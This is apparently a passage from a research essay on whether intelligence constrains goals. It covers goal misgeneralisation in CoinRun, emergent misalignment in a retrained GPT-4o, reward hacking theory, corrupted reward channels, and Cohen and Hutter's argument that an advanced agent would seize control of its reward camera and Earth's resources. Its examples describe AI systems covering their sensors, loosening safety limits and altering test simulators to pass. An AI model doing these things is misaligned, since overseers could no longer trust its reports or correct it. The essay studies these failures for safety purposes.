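A commenter replied that the weak version still holds despite these arguments. In principle, an arbitrarily intelligent agent could have any coherent utility function, as long as it was written in terms of an ontology that closely matched reality. Taylor didn't dispute this, and said that things like paperclip maximisers seemed possible. They disagreed mostly about degree. Taylor suspects that intelligence very nearly determines goals, at about 3 degrees from fully diagonal, while the commenter guessed 60. Taylor admits that it's unclear what such a number would measure.

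The argument from ontology seems strongest as a warning that goals may drift. A robot whose initial goal was a clean floor could reinterpret "clean" each time it learned something, and end up with a goal its designers wouldn't recognise. But many reinterpretations would be possible, and the argument gives no reason to expect most robots to arrive at the same one.

### What competition selects for

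*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts Taylor's view that goals shift as agents learn, and adds that they shift in a particular direction. This idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who held that selection turns agents towards drives such as self-preservation and gaining resources, and not just as tools for other ends. The essay predicts that among agents that improve themselves and compete, those that want intelligence for its own sake will have an advantage, but not that this will be good for humans.

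The essay argues that a paperclip maximiser has two burdens that a rival wanting only to become more intelligent avoids. To dominate its rivals, the maximiser would have to learn a lot of physics and strategy, and as it learned, it would have to keep translating its goal, which is defined in terms of everyday objects, into its latest theory of what the world is made of. It would also have to refuse any change to its motives that would make it more competitive but less devoted to paperclips.

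Even a small disadvantage could be decisive if the competition went on for long enough. In Christiano's single race, a 5% handicap hardly mattered. Suppose instead that paperclip maximisers compete with an equally large population of other agents for 100 rounds, and multiply by 5% less in each round. At the end, they would be outnumbered about 170 to 1.

This assumes that the competition continues. The essay concedes that one agent might instead win quickly, disable everyone else and lock in its goal, and calls this the real crux. It answers that such an agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully foresee. But an agent can need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake. With no rivals left, a paperclip maximiser could also survive being 5% less efficient.

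A commenter on the essay doubted that selection favours intelligence, noting that ants are enormously successful without much of it. The commenter suggested that small programs that copied themselves using few resources, mutated quickly and took useful tricks from competitors might outdo a few very clever agents. The author replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That is a fair point about ants, but the programs would adapt far faster. Thinking also uses energy, so competition can remove intelligence when its benefits don't justify the energy it uses.

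The essay also calls it odd that an agent could conquer the world and never notice that its goal was an accident of training. A defender of orthogonality would say that the agent could notice and not mind, just as people who know that evolution made them love their children don't usually love them any less.

The extra work of translation, even if it is real, doesn't count against the strong version of the thesis, because an agent that makes paperclips for pay also has to keep track of what counts as a paperclip. The selection argument is better understood as an objection to the bold version. If it is right, the agents that exist after a long period of competition will mostly have similar goals.

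*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, also starts from natural selection but draws almost the opposite conclusion about AI. Organisms evolved inner substitutes for selection, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Competition for resources also gave animals drives to dominate. People, however, select AI systems by keeping the ones that are useful to them. The paper therefore predicts that AI will be submissive, and more likely to flatter its users than to fight them.

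So the traits that selection favours depend on what makes a competitor win. The essay describes agents competing for resources, and the paper describes products competing for customers. Both descriptions could be accurate at different times, so it is hard to derive a general law about intelligence and goals from either.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also argues that any intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant, because it can't consider everything that might happen. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. Ordinary life has even more possibilities, so an intelligent agent has to ignore almost all of them. Language models learn to do this from human writing, which is full of human values. The paper says there is zero chance that a model asked to design an efficient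 paperclip factory would propose human flesh as a raw material.

The calculation shows that every agent needs shortcuts, but not that the shortcuts have to include human values. Chess programs face the same 10⁸⁸ games, and they play superbly with no goal except winning, by learning which positions are promising for that goal. A paperclip maximiser could perhaps learn in the same way which facts matter for making paperclips. The argument is more convincing for systems that learn mainly from human text, because they may well pick up knowledge and values together. Experimenters can test whether the two stay together after further training.

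### The agents that ran past the coin

An early test used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. A program generated the levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

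The experimenters then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had kept their skill but were using it for something other than what had earned them reward, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. This differs from exploiting a faulty reward, because the reward here was what the experimenters intended, and the agents scored badly on it.

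When the experimenters placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games:

- Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
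- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys. When keys were twice as common as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, though half of them were useless.

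In the last game, the agent sometimes even tried to pick up the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Keys had been valuable only as a means, but they were now guiding its behaviour.

The CoinRun agent may not have had a single goal. It had two parts: a "critic", which estimated how much reward was coming, and an "actor", which chose the moves. The experimenters compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels. The estimates were highest near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. The experimenters then changed the wall so that the agent could pass through it. If the actor had been aiming for the place the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped at the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running to the right.

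This supports the claim in *Orthogonality is expensive* that trained agents often have no separate part that holds the goal. Replacing the critic's estimates after training wouldn't have changed where the actor ran.

The claim that the agents pursued the wrong goal, and weren't just confused, also needs some justification. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether a path is better explained by an agent heading for some goal or by a device following arbitrary rules. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent, but only 0.07 for a path that got stuck after the starting point moved. The method needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so they didn't apply it to CoinRun.

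These were simple game-playing networks from 2022, so the results aren't direct evidence about highly intelligent minds. They do count against the idea that an agent learns the intended goal along with the skill to achieve it. But they also count against the bold version, because the goals weren't random. They followed from regularities in the training levels, and anyone who knew that the coin was always on the right could have guessed what might go wrong.

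### Retraining a language model

Language models allow a more direct test of whether knowledge and values are tied together. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Nothing in the examples was about ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it did this about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

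Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That model didn't become hostile, so the apparent motive for writing the code mattered as well as the code itself.

The experimenters left incoherent replies out of their count, so the hostile answers came from a model that could still understand a question and write a fluent answer. This is a problem for the claim that a language model's knowledge and human values are inseparable. The model learned both from the same text, but a fairly small amount of further training changed its values far more than its knowledge.

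Training on one narrow habit also changed many values at once, so the model's values seem to be tied to each other. Designers might find it hard to adjust one without moving the rest. This does not refute the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which is about whether values are tied to intelligence, and the experiment gives critics little evidence that they are.

### Coherence and scale

More capable models might still differ from less capable ones in how consistent their preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function that explained the choices. A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better, and those models were less likely to have circular preferences. Geraschenko had suspected that intelligence would rule out circular preferences, and this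 result is some evidence that it at least makes them rarer.

The larger models' preferences also resembled one another more. This correlation between capability and goals appears to contradict the bold version, but developers train large models on much of the same text, so the similarity may come from the shared training data rather than the models' intelligence. The experiment also measured what models chose when asked, which may differ from what they would do.

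Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at behaviour on tasks instead. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes have no consistent direction.

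On coding tasks, they scored each program by which tests it passed. Applied to a single test, the definition gives these values:

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered science and general knowledge questions, fixed software bugs, and responded to questions designed to reveal risky attitudes. On all of these tasks, the models were more erratic when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

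Part of the reason is that models reason for longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues controlled for this by splitting attempts at the same question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

The effect of size was less clear. With the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. As the models grew, their remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent. Their errors on the hardest questions became less consistent or stayed about the same, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. As the networks grew, they got better at aiming for the right result faster than they got better at reaching it reliably, so variance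 came to account for most of the error.

They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence, since people may find it harder to see what a complicated organisation is trying to do than what an ant is.

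Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad goal. If so, the usual picture of a paperclip maximiser would be misleading, because the most capable systems would be the hardest to describe as having a single final goal. Intelligence would then be linked to goals in a way the bold version leaves out. The weak version would be unaffected, since it requires only that a coherent paperclip maximiser be possible.

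That conclusion calls for caution. The table shows that for a single test, incoherence is just the chance of passing, so a program can look more incoherent because it has improved. This might explain some of the increase with size, though not the difference between long and short attempts that were equally accurate. Variance can also come from ignorance, even in an agent with a perfectly stable goal. A model that gives five different answers to a hard chemistry question may be guessing.

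Erratic failures are also easier to reduce than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence, because random mistakes, unlike shared ones, tend to cancel out. If developers build systems that make many attempts and keep the most common answer, the remaining errors will be the ones the model makes every time.

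## How a proxy differs from its target, and what recognising the difference means

A consistent error is hardest to remove when the system's own score counts it as a success. If the cleaning robot covers its sensor instead of sweeping, the proxy X rises from 0.8 to 1 while the target Y falls from 0.8 to 0. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse and colleagues, bases its formal definition on changes like this one.

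### Hackable proxies

A policy gives the probability that an agent will take each action in each situation. X and Y are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

E[X | π′] > E[X | π] and E[Y | π′] < E[Y | π]

Changing from π to π′ raises the expected proxy and lowers the expected target. For the robot, π is sweeping and π′ is covering. One such pair is enough, even if most other changes raise both.

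*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that subtracting Y from X gives a gap whose size depends on the proxy's units. If the sensor read from 0 to 100, for example, honest sweeping would produce a gap of 79.2. But changing the units doesn't affect which of two policies scores higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, a proxy and its target can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same expected value or both rank all policies in the same order. The abstract mentions only the first case. Both cases are uninteresting, because a constant proxy gives no guidance and a proxy with the same ranking as the target is as good as the target.

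The reason is that expected reward is linear. It is a sum over situations and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy leads to it. If the cleaning robot acts only once, "how often" is just a probability. If it sweeps with probability *s* and covers the sensor with probability *c*, then

E[X] = 0.8*s* + *c* and E[Y] = 0.8*s*

Suppose *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, so that X averages 0.6 and Y averages 0.4. On a graph of *s* against *c*, the policies that keep X at 0.6 form a straight line, and so do the policies that keep Y at 0.4. The lines cross at the current policy and divide the policies around it into four wedges. X and Y are both higher in one wedge, both lower in another, and change in opposite directions in the remaining two. For example, moving to *s* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.3 raises X to 0.62 and lowers Y to 0.32.

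Any two lines that cross leave wedges like these, so the lines must coincide to avoid them, and X and Y must rise in the same direction. Because both quantities are linear, they then rank all policies the same way. The full proof uses the same idea in more dimensions. It needs only a set of policies with room for small changes in every direction, so considering only policies that come close to the highest possible X doesn't rule out the wedges.

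More proxies are safe when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Suppose an owner cares equally about an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and a robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's preferences. One that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the opposite. Skalse and colleagues showed that any reward on a finite list has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial (scoring every policy the same) nor equivalent to the reward (ranking the policies identically). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line.

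The first proxy stops being safe if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1. Even without randomising, the robot could get a perfect score and never clean the kitchen, so an unhackable proxy isn't necessarily sufficient.

A proxy can be hackable without causing any problem. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, partly because it treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to find that policy.

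### When maximising a proxy does harm

Whether a gap between a proxy and its target does harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If nobody else cleans, a robot that covers its sensor leaves the floor as dirty as an idle robot would, so covering the sensor is useless but not harmful.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking relative to a reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy X must be correlated with the target Y under the reference policy, and X is hackable if maximising it produces less Y than that policy does. Suppose the reference robot sweeps nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. X and Y always agree under this policy, and Y averages 0.72. Maximising X reduces Y to 0, so X is hackable. If maximising a different proxy gave a Y of 0.75, that proxy would not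 be hackable, even though constant sweeping would give 0.8.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the value of deploying no agent as its baseline. To distinguish minor harm, such as a broken vase, from disaster, it adds a second reference value, the value of a future unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, such a future could be a world of random blocks where a player had been building a city. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent moves the outcome from the first value towards the second. In one of the paper's examples the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so a result worth 3.9 has a degree of catastrophe of about one half.

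One common way for a proxy to do harm is by omitting something that matters. The philosopher Sven Neth studies this in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), using a model from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020). In the model, the world has several features, and increasing any of them uses limited resources. If an optimiser pushes the proxy to its highest possible value, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimiser could move resources from an omitted feature to one the proxy includes and score higher.

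Suppose total value is happiness plus beauty, *x* + *y*. Neither can go below 0, and resources allow any combination for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Pursuing this crude proxy would lower the total from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but raise it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started with 2 of each.

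Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition under which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. Neth objects that their condition guarantees a loss only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and that it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. His alternative, "Actual Balance", requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. This is true if the world starts with 3 of each feature but not if it starts with 2. Where it is true, maximising the proxy eventually does harm, but the model doesn't specify how soon, and the proxy may do a lot of good first.

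A proxy can also fail by including too much. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe an agent that must go through an unpleasant step to reach a prize, then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the step has a reward of −1, the prize is worth 100 and the wait averages 100 moves. Each round earns 99 in about 102 moves, or 0.97 per move. Now suppose the proxy gives the step a reward of 5 instead of −1 because it leads to the prize. Under the proxy, repeating the rounds earns about 1.03 per move, but staying at the step for ever earns 5. Staying there earns −1 per move under the true reward, the worst possible result.

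A system that learns its reward from people's choices can easily mistake a means for an end. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between actions partly by what they expect to happen later, a common learning method can treat that expected value as immediate reward. They cite an agent trained on this kind of reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level. Their theorem about this kind of failure covers only one small example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

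The most pessimistic of these results, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), concerns very capable agents given a proxy that scores only outcomes and that the designers fix in advance. For example, a coding agent that manages an electricity grid might be rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It could reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that it still passed. Designers could patch that loophole, but there may be too many others to list.

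A safe proxy must provably contain at least *D*/*a* bits of information about what the designers want. Here *a* is the agent's best chance, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome, and *D* is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. Dividing by *a* accounts for backup plans, which are needed because most of the outcomes the designers might approve of will turn out to be unattainable.

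How worrying this is depends on the sizes of *D* and *a*. If *D* were 2 bits and *a* were one in a million, the designers would need at least 2 million bits, or only a quarter of a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive totals because they suppose that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption for clusters of similar outcomes, but human preferences probably have much more structure than that. For example, someone who likes clean kitchens generally likes them whatever the town or the weather.

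In their model, the danger comes from skill, since an untrained humanoid robot that moved at random would just fall over. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy containing very little information can be better than nothing if the agent optimises it only gently.

Gentle optimisation has problems too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output with a middling proxy score can slow learning. Suppose a covered sensor read 0.6 instead of 1. A perfect maximiser of X would sweep, because sweeping scores 0.8. But a robot that began by choosing among its three actions at random would average about 0.47. Covering the sensor would beat that average, so training might stall there for a while.

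### Three senses of recognising the gap

A robot could learn to cover its sensor by trial and error without knowing anything about floors. Recognising the gap takes more, and can mean any of three things:

- **Having a concept of Y.** The agent can represent Y as something separate from X, and so can represent a situation in which X is high and Y is low.
- **Having evidence that X and Y differ.** The agent has information that makes such a situation likely, either now or if it takes some action.
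- **Treating the difference as a reason.** The difference counts, for the agent, for or against doing something.

An ordinary thermostat does none of these. Its X is the sensor's reading and its Y is the temperature of the room. If someone puts a candle under the sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. The thermostat has no representation of the room's temperature separate from the reading. An engineer could add a second sensor and an alarm that sounds when the two disagree by more than 3 degrees. This would catch many faults, but the thermostat would only be comparing one reading with another, and candles under both sensors could still turn the heating off without setting off the alarm.

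A cleaning robot that has a detailed model of floors but values only its readings recognises the gap in the first two senses, since it knows that the floor under a covered sensor is still dirty. Suppose the owner has a probability *q* of inspecting the floor and resetting the score to 0 if the sensor is covered. Covering the sensor is then worth 1 − *q*, so the robot sweeps if *q* is above 0.2. It now treats the gap as a reason to act, but only because doing so helps it get a high reading.

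A person selling a bicycle for cash usually recognises counterfeit money in all three senses. The seller knows that a note can look genuine without being genuine, notices a missing watermark, and refuses the note because of it. If the forgery were perfect, the seller would still understand the difference and care about it, but would have no evidence that the note was fake. A crook might notice the same missing watermark, take the notes at a discount, and spend them somewhere too dark for anyone to check. The crook also treats the difference as a reason, but for avoiding banks rather than refusing the notes, so it matters what an agent takes the difference to be a reason for.

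| Case | Concept of Y | Evidence of a gap | Reason to prefer Y for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a candle under it | No | No | No |
| Robot that models floors but values readings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seller who notices a missing watermark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Seller offered a perfect forgery | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

The last column reads "not necessarily" because few people want genuine money for its own sake rather than for what it buys. A seller who was certain that every shop and bank would always accept the forgery might not mind it, apart from any scruples about fraud. Refusing a fake therefore doesn't show that real money is someone's final goal, just as a robot's sweeping under threat of inspection doesn't show that it wants a clean floor.

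An agent can also have a concept of Y without knowing that Y was the target. The robot could understand that the floor was dirty without knowing that anyone had wanted it clean.

### What "only ever represents X" could mean

People sometimes ask how an agent that represents only X could find out that X is not what its designers wanted. The answer depends on which part of the agent is supposed to represent only X.

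If X is the agent's only concept, it cannot think that X differs from Y. The thermostat is in this position. More intelligence wouldn't help if it only made the agent better at finding ways to raise X, without giving it new concepts.

If X is only the agent's goal, its world model may still contain Y. Suppose the robot follows the expected-utility rule and describes each outcome by both its reading, *x*, and the cleanliness of the floor, *y*. If its utility is just the reading, it chooses the policy with the highest value of

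E[U | π] = Σ P(*x*, *y* | π) × *x*

The robot's utility does not depend on the floor's cleanliness, although its probabilities take it into account. Under the covering policy, its model assigns a probability of 1 to the outcome where the reading is 1 and the floor's cleanliness is 0. The robot therefore represents the difference between the reading and the floor's cleanliness exactly, but still gives the policy a score of 1.

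The robot may need to know *y* to predict *x*. Knowing how much dirt will be left after ten minutes of sweeping helps it predict what an uncovered sensor will read then. An agent whose goal concerns only sensor readings can therefore have a good reason to learn about the state of the floor.

The phrase could also mean that X is the only information the agent receives. That limits the agent's evidence but doesn't directly determine which concepts it has. A robot that received only dirt readings might still explain them by supposing that there was a floor. It is a separate question whether those readings could ever show that the explanation was right.

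Running these meanings together makes the puzzle look easy, but in opposite directions. One argument concludes that the agent can never notice the gap:

1. The agent represents only X.
2. To notice that X and Y differ, an agent must represent both.
3. Therefore the agent cannot notice that they differ.

This argument is valid if "represents" means the same thing throughout. The second premise is about concepts, so the first must be too. But people usually support the first premise by saying that the designers rewarded the agent for X, which at most shows something about its goal, not its concepts.

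The other argument concludes that an intelligent agent will correct itself:

1. A highly intelligent agent will have an accurate model of the world, including Y.
2. It will therefore notice that X and Y differ.
3. Therefore it will stop pursuing X and pursue Y.

The first two steps are plausible if the agent has enough evidence. The third happens only if the agent treats the difference as a reason to prefer Y, and the first two steps don't ensure that it will. For example, the robot with the formula above covers its sensor even though its model is accurate.

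A mistaken world model can produce the same behaviour as a proxy goal. For example, a robot might want a clean floor but wrongly predict that putting a cloth over its sensor will clean it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would also reverse it, even with a correct model. Someone who only watched this robot and one with a proxy goal cover their sensors couldn't tell which had the wrong goal and which had the wrong beliefs. Showing both robots that the floor is still dirty could distinguish them, because only the one that wants a clean floor would then take the cloth off.

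## When the evidence cannot separate proxy from target

Showing a robot the dirty floor helps only if the robot already knows that the floor is what matters. Suppose its goal is to do whatever its designers want, but its only evidence of what they want is the numerical reward it receives after each action. Even if it can see the floor and knows how a cloth affects its sensor, it still has to work out whether the designers mean to reward clean floors or covered sensors.

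### Rewards that may be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a mathematical form. In their model, each state of the world *s* has a true reward, which plays the part of Y, and the agent never receives it. The agent receives an observed reward, X, which a corruption function C produces from the true one:

X(*s*) = Cₛ(Y(*s*))

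All rewards lie between 0 and 1. C has a subscript because the corruption can differ from state to state. While the robot's sensor is uncovered, C returns the true reward unchanged, so 0.8 stays 0.8. When a cloth covers the sensor, C turns every true reward into 1.

The model covers several kinds of error. The reward may be badly chosen, as in a boat-racing game where an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race. The equipment may also be faulty. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives it the maximum reward for standing there. Or the agent may hijack its own reward channel. Averaging many readings removes random noise but not these errors, since 100 readings taken through a cloth average exactly 1.

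Everitt and colleagues score an agent by its regret, which is the true reward the best policy for its world would have collected minus the true reward the agent is expected to collect. If sweeping earns a true reward of 0.8 per round and covering the sensor earns none, a robot that covers its sensor for ten rounds has a regret of 8. An agent's worst-case regret is its largest regret across the worlds it might be in.

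### Every world has a mirror image

If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can do well in all worlds. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half the highest regret any policy could suffer. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, a name for results showing that no method succeeds on every possible problem.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which good states are bad and bad states are good:

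Y′(*s*) = 1 − Y(*s*)

C′ₛ(*y*) = Cₛ(1 − *y*)

The mirror's corruption function undoes the reversal, so the observed reward is the same as before:

C′ₛ(Y′(*s*)) = Cₛ(1 − (1 − Y(*s*))) = Cₛ(Y(*s*)) = X(*s*)

Since the agent observes the same things in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both. Suppose it collects a total true reward of G over *t* steps in the original world, where the best possible total is M and the worst is *m*. In the mirror it collects *t* − G, and the best possible total is *t* − *m*. Its regret is M − G in the original and G − *m* in the mirror. These add up to M − *m* whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is at least half of M − *m*, which is the largest regret any policy could have in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − *m* is largest proves the theorem.

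For the cleaning robot, call the world of the running example World A:

| Action | Observed reward | True reward in World A | True reward in the mirror | Regret in World A | Regret in the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sweep | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cover the sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

A robot that always sweeps or always covers its sensor risks a regret of 0.8 per round. If it sweeps with probability *s* and otherwise covers the sensor, its regret is 0.8(1 − *s*) in World A and 0.8*s* in the mirror. An even mix gives a regret of 0.4 in both worlds, which is the lowest worst-case regret any strategy can achieve.

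Adding more worlds raises the robot's possible regret. If any true rewards between 0 and 1 are possible, the robot also has to allow for a world in which doing nothing is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Its safest policy is then to choose each action a third of the time, and its regret could still be as high as two-thirds.

Sweeping removes the same dirt in both worlds, and the robot can watch it go. The worlds differ in what the designers want. In the mirror world, they dislike clean floors and have a sensor that reports their wishes backwards. So the robot can have a concept of a clean floor, and plenty of evidence that its readings don't always match the floor, without any evidence that a clean floor is the target. Studying the dirt more closely won't provide that evidence. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about the robot in the shower. It could leave and bake cakes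 for reward instead, but for all it knows, the cake reward is the corrupt one.

The mirror may deserve little weight. Everitt and colleagues say the theorem isn't surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true rewards. Worst-case regret also doesn't account for how unlikely the worst case is. A robot that gave the mirror a probability of 1% and World A the other 99% would expect to lose only 0.008 per round by sweeping, which is a fair reason not to despair. But the 1% can't come from the rewards, because they fit both worlds equally well. Somebody has to build it into the robot or supply other evidence.

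Everitt and colleagues then ruled out most of the strange worlds by assuming that only a limited number of states have corrupt rewards, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They considered one agent that maximises expected observed reward and another that maximises expected true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence. Designers would presumably prefer the second, but even under these assumptions, both agents can lose nearly as much as possible.

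Suppose there are ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent assumes that at most two of these rewards are wrong. It visits every room and settles in the one it thinks best, say the one with an observed reward of 1. That room's true reward could be 0.1, and the room with an observed reward of 0.1 could have a true reward of 1. Only two rewards would be wrong, as the agent assumed, but at every step it would get 0.9 less than it would in the best room, for as long as it runs.

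This is again a worst case, and the agent would do better in most worlds with two wrong rewards. But it shows that even an agent whose final goal is Y can end up with very little of it because its evidence is too poor. The agent learns about each room only from inside it, so nothing ever contradicts an inflated reward. Feedback about one state from another can let the agent tell true rewards from inflated ones, and so can extra assumptions. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019), for example, assumes that true rewards vary smoothly between similar states while corrupt ones change abruptly.

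### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that experimented to tell the proxy from the target would make things worse. They analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes, and conclude that it can never separate the message from the thing the message is about. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may decide that sending the reward was what pleased them, and they write that "no observation can refute that".

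Their main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. The box is always right, so nobody can blame what follows on a badly chosen measure of goodness. Two models explain the agent's past rewards equally well:

- The reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is further from the agent.
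- The reward equals the number the camera sees. He calls this the proximal model.

In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter describe how an agent could test these models. The agent puts a piece of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent drops the distal model and starts maximising what the camera sees.

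Cohen listed the assumptions behind the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, which includes seeking information that is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the distal model over the proximal one.
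4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. Some course of action would give the agent secure control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any contest it is possible to win.

Whether an agent can tell a proxy from a target depends only on the first four assumptions, which lead to the experiment. The last two are about how much damage follows. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to want all the usable energy on Earth to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, which would leave none for anyone else.

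The second and fourth assumptions come down to a calculation that the cleaning robot could make. Suppose it has never covered its sensor. It thinks there is a probability *p* that covering would bring a reward of 1 every time, and that otherwise covering would bring nothing. One test costs it a round of sweeping, worth 0.8, if covering doesn't work. If covering does work, the robot gains 0.2 in every round from then on. With N rounds left, the test is worthwhile when

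0.2*p*N > 0.8(1 − *p*)

The robot should run the test when more than 36 rounds remain if *p* is 0.1, or when more than 3,996 remain if *p* is 0.001. An agent with a long enough future therefore has reason to test even quite unlikely ideas about its reward.

### What covering the sensor can refute

The robot's experiment can refute a claim about what the reward will be, but not a claim about what the reward is meant to indicate. Similarly, if burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, that refutes the theory that the alarm sounds only when there is a fire, but not the theory that it is meant to warn people about fires.

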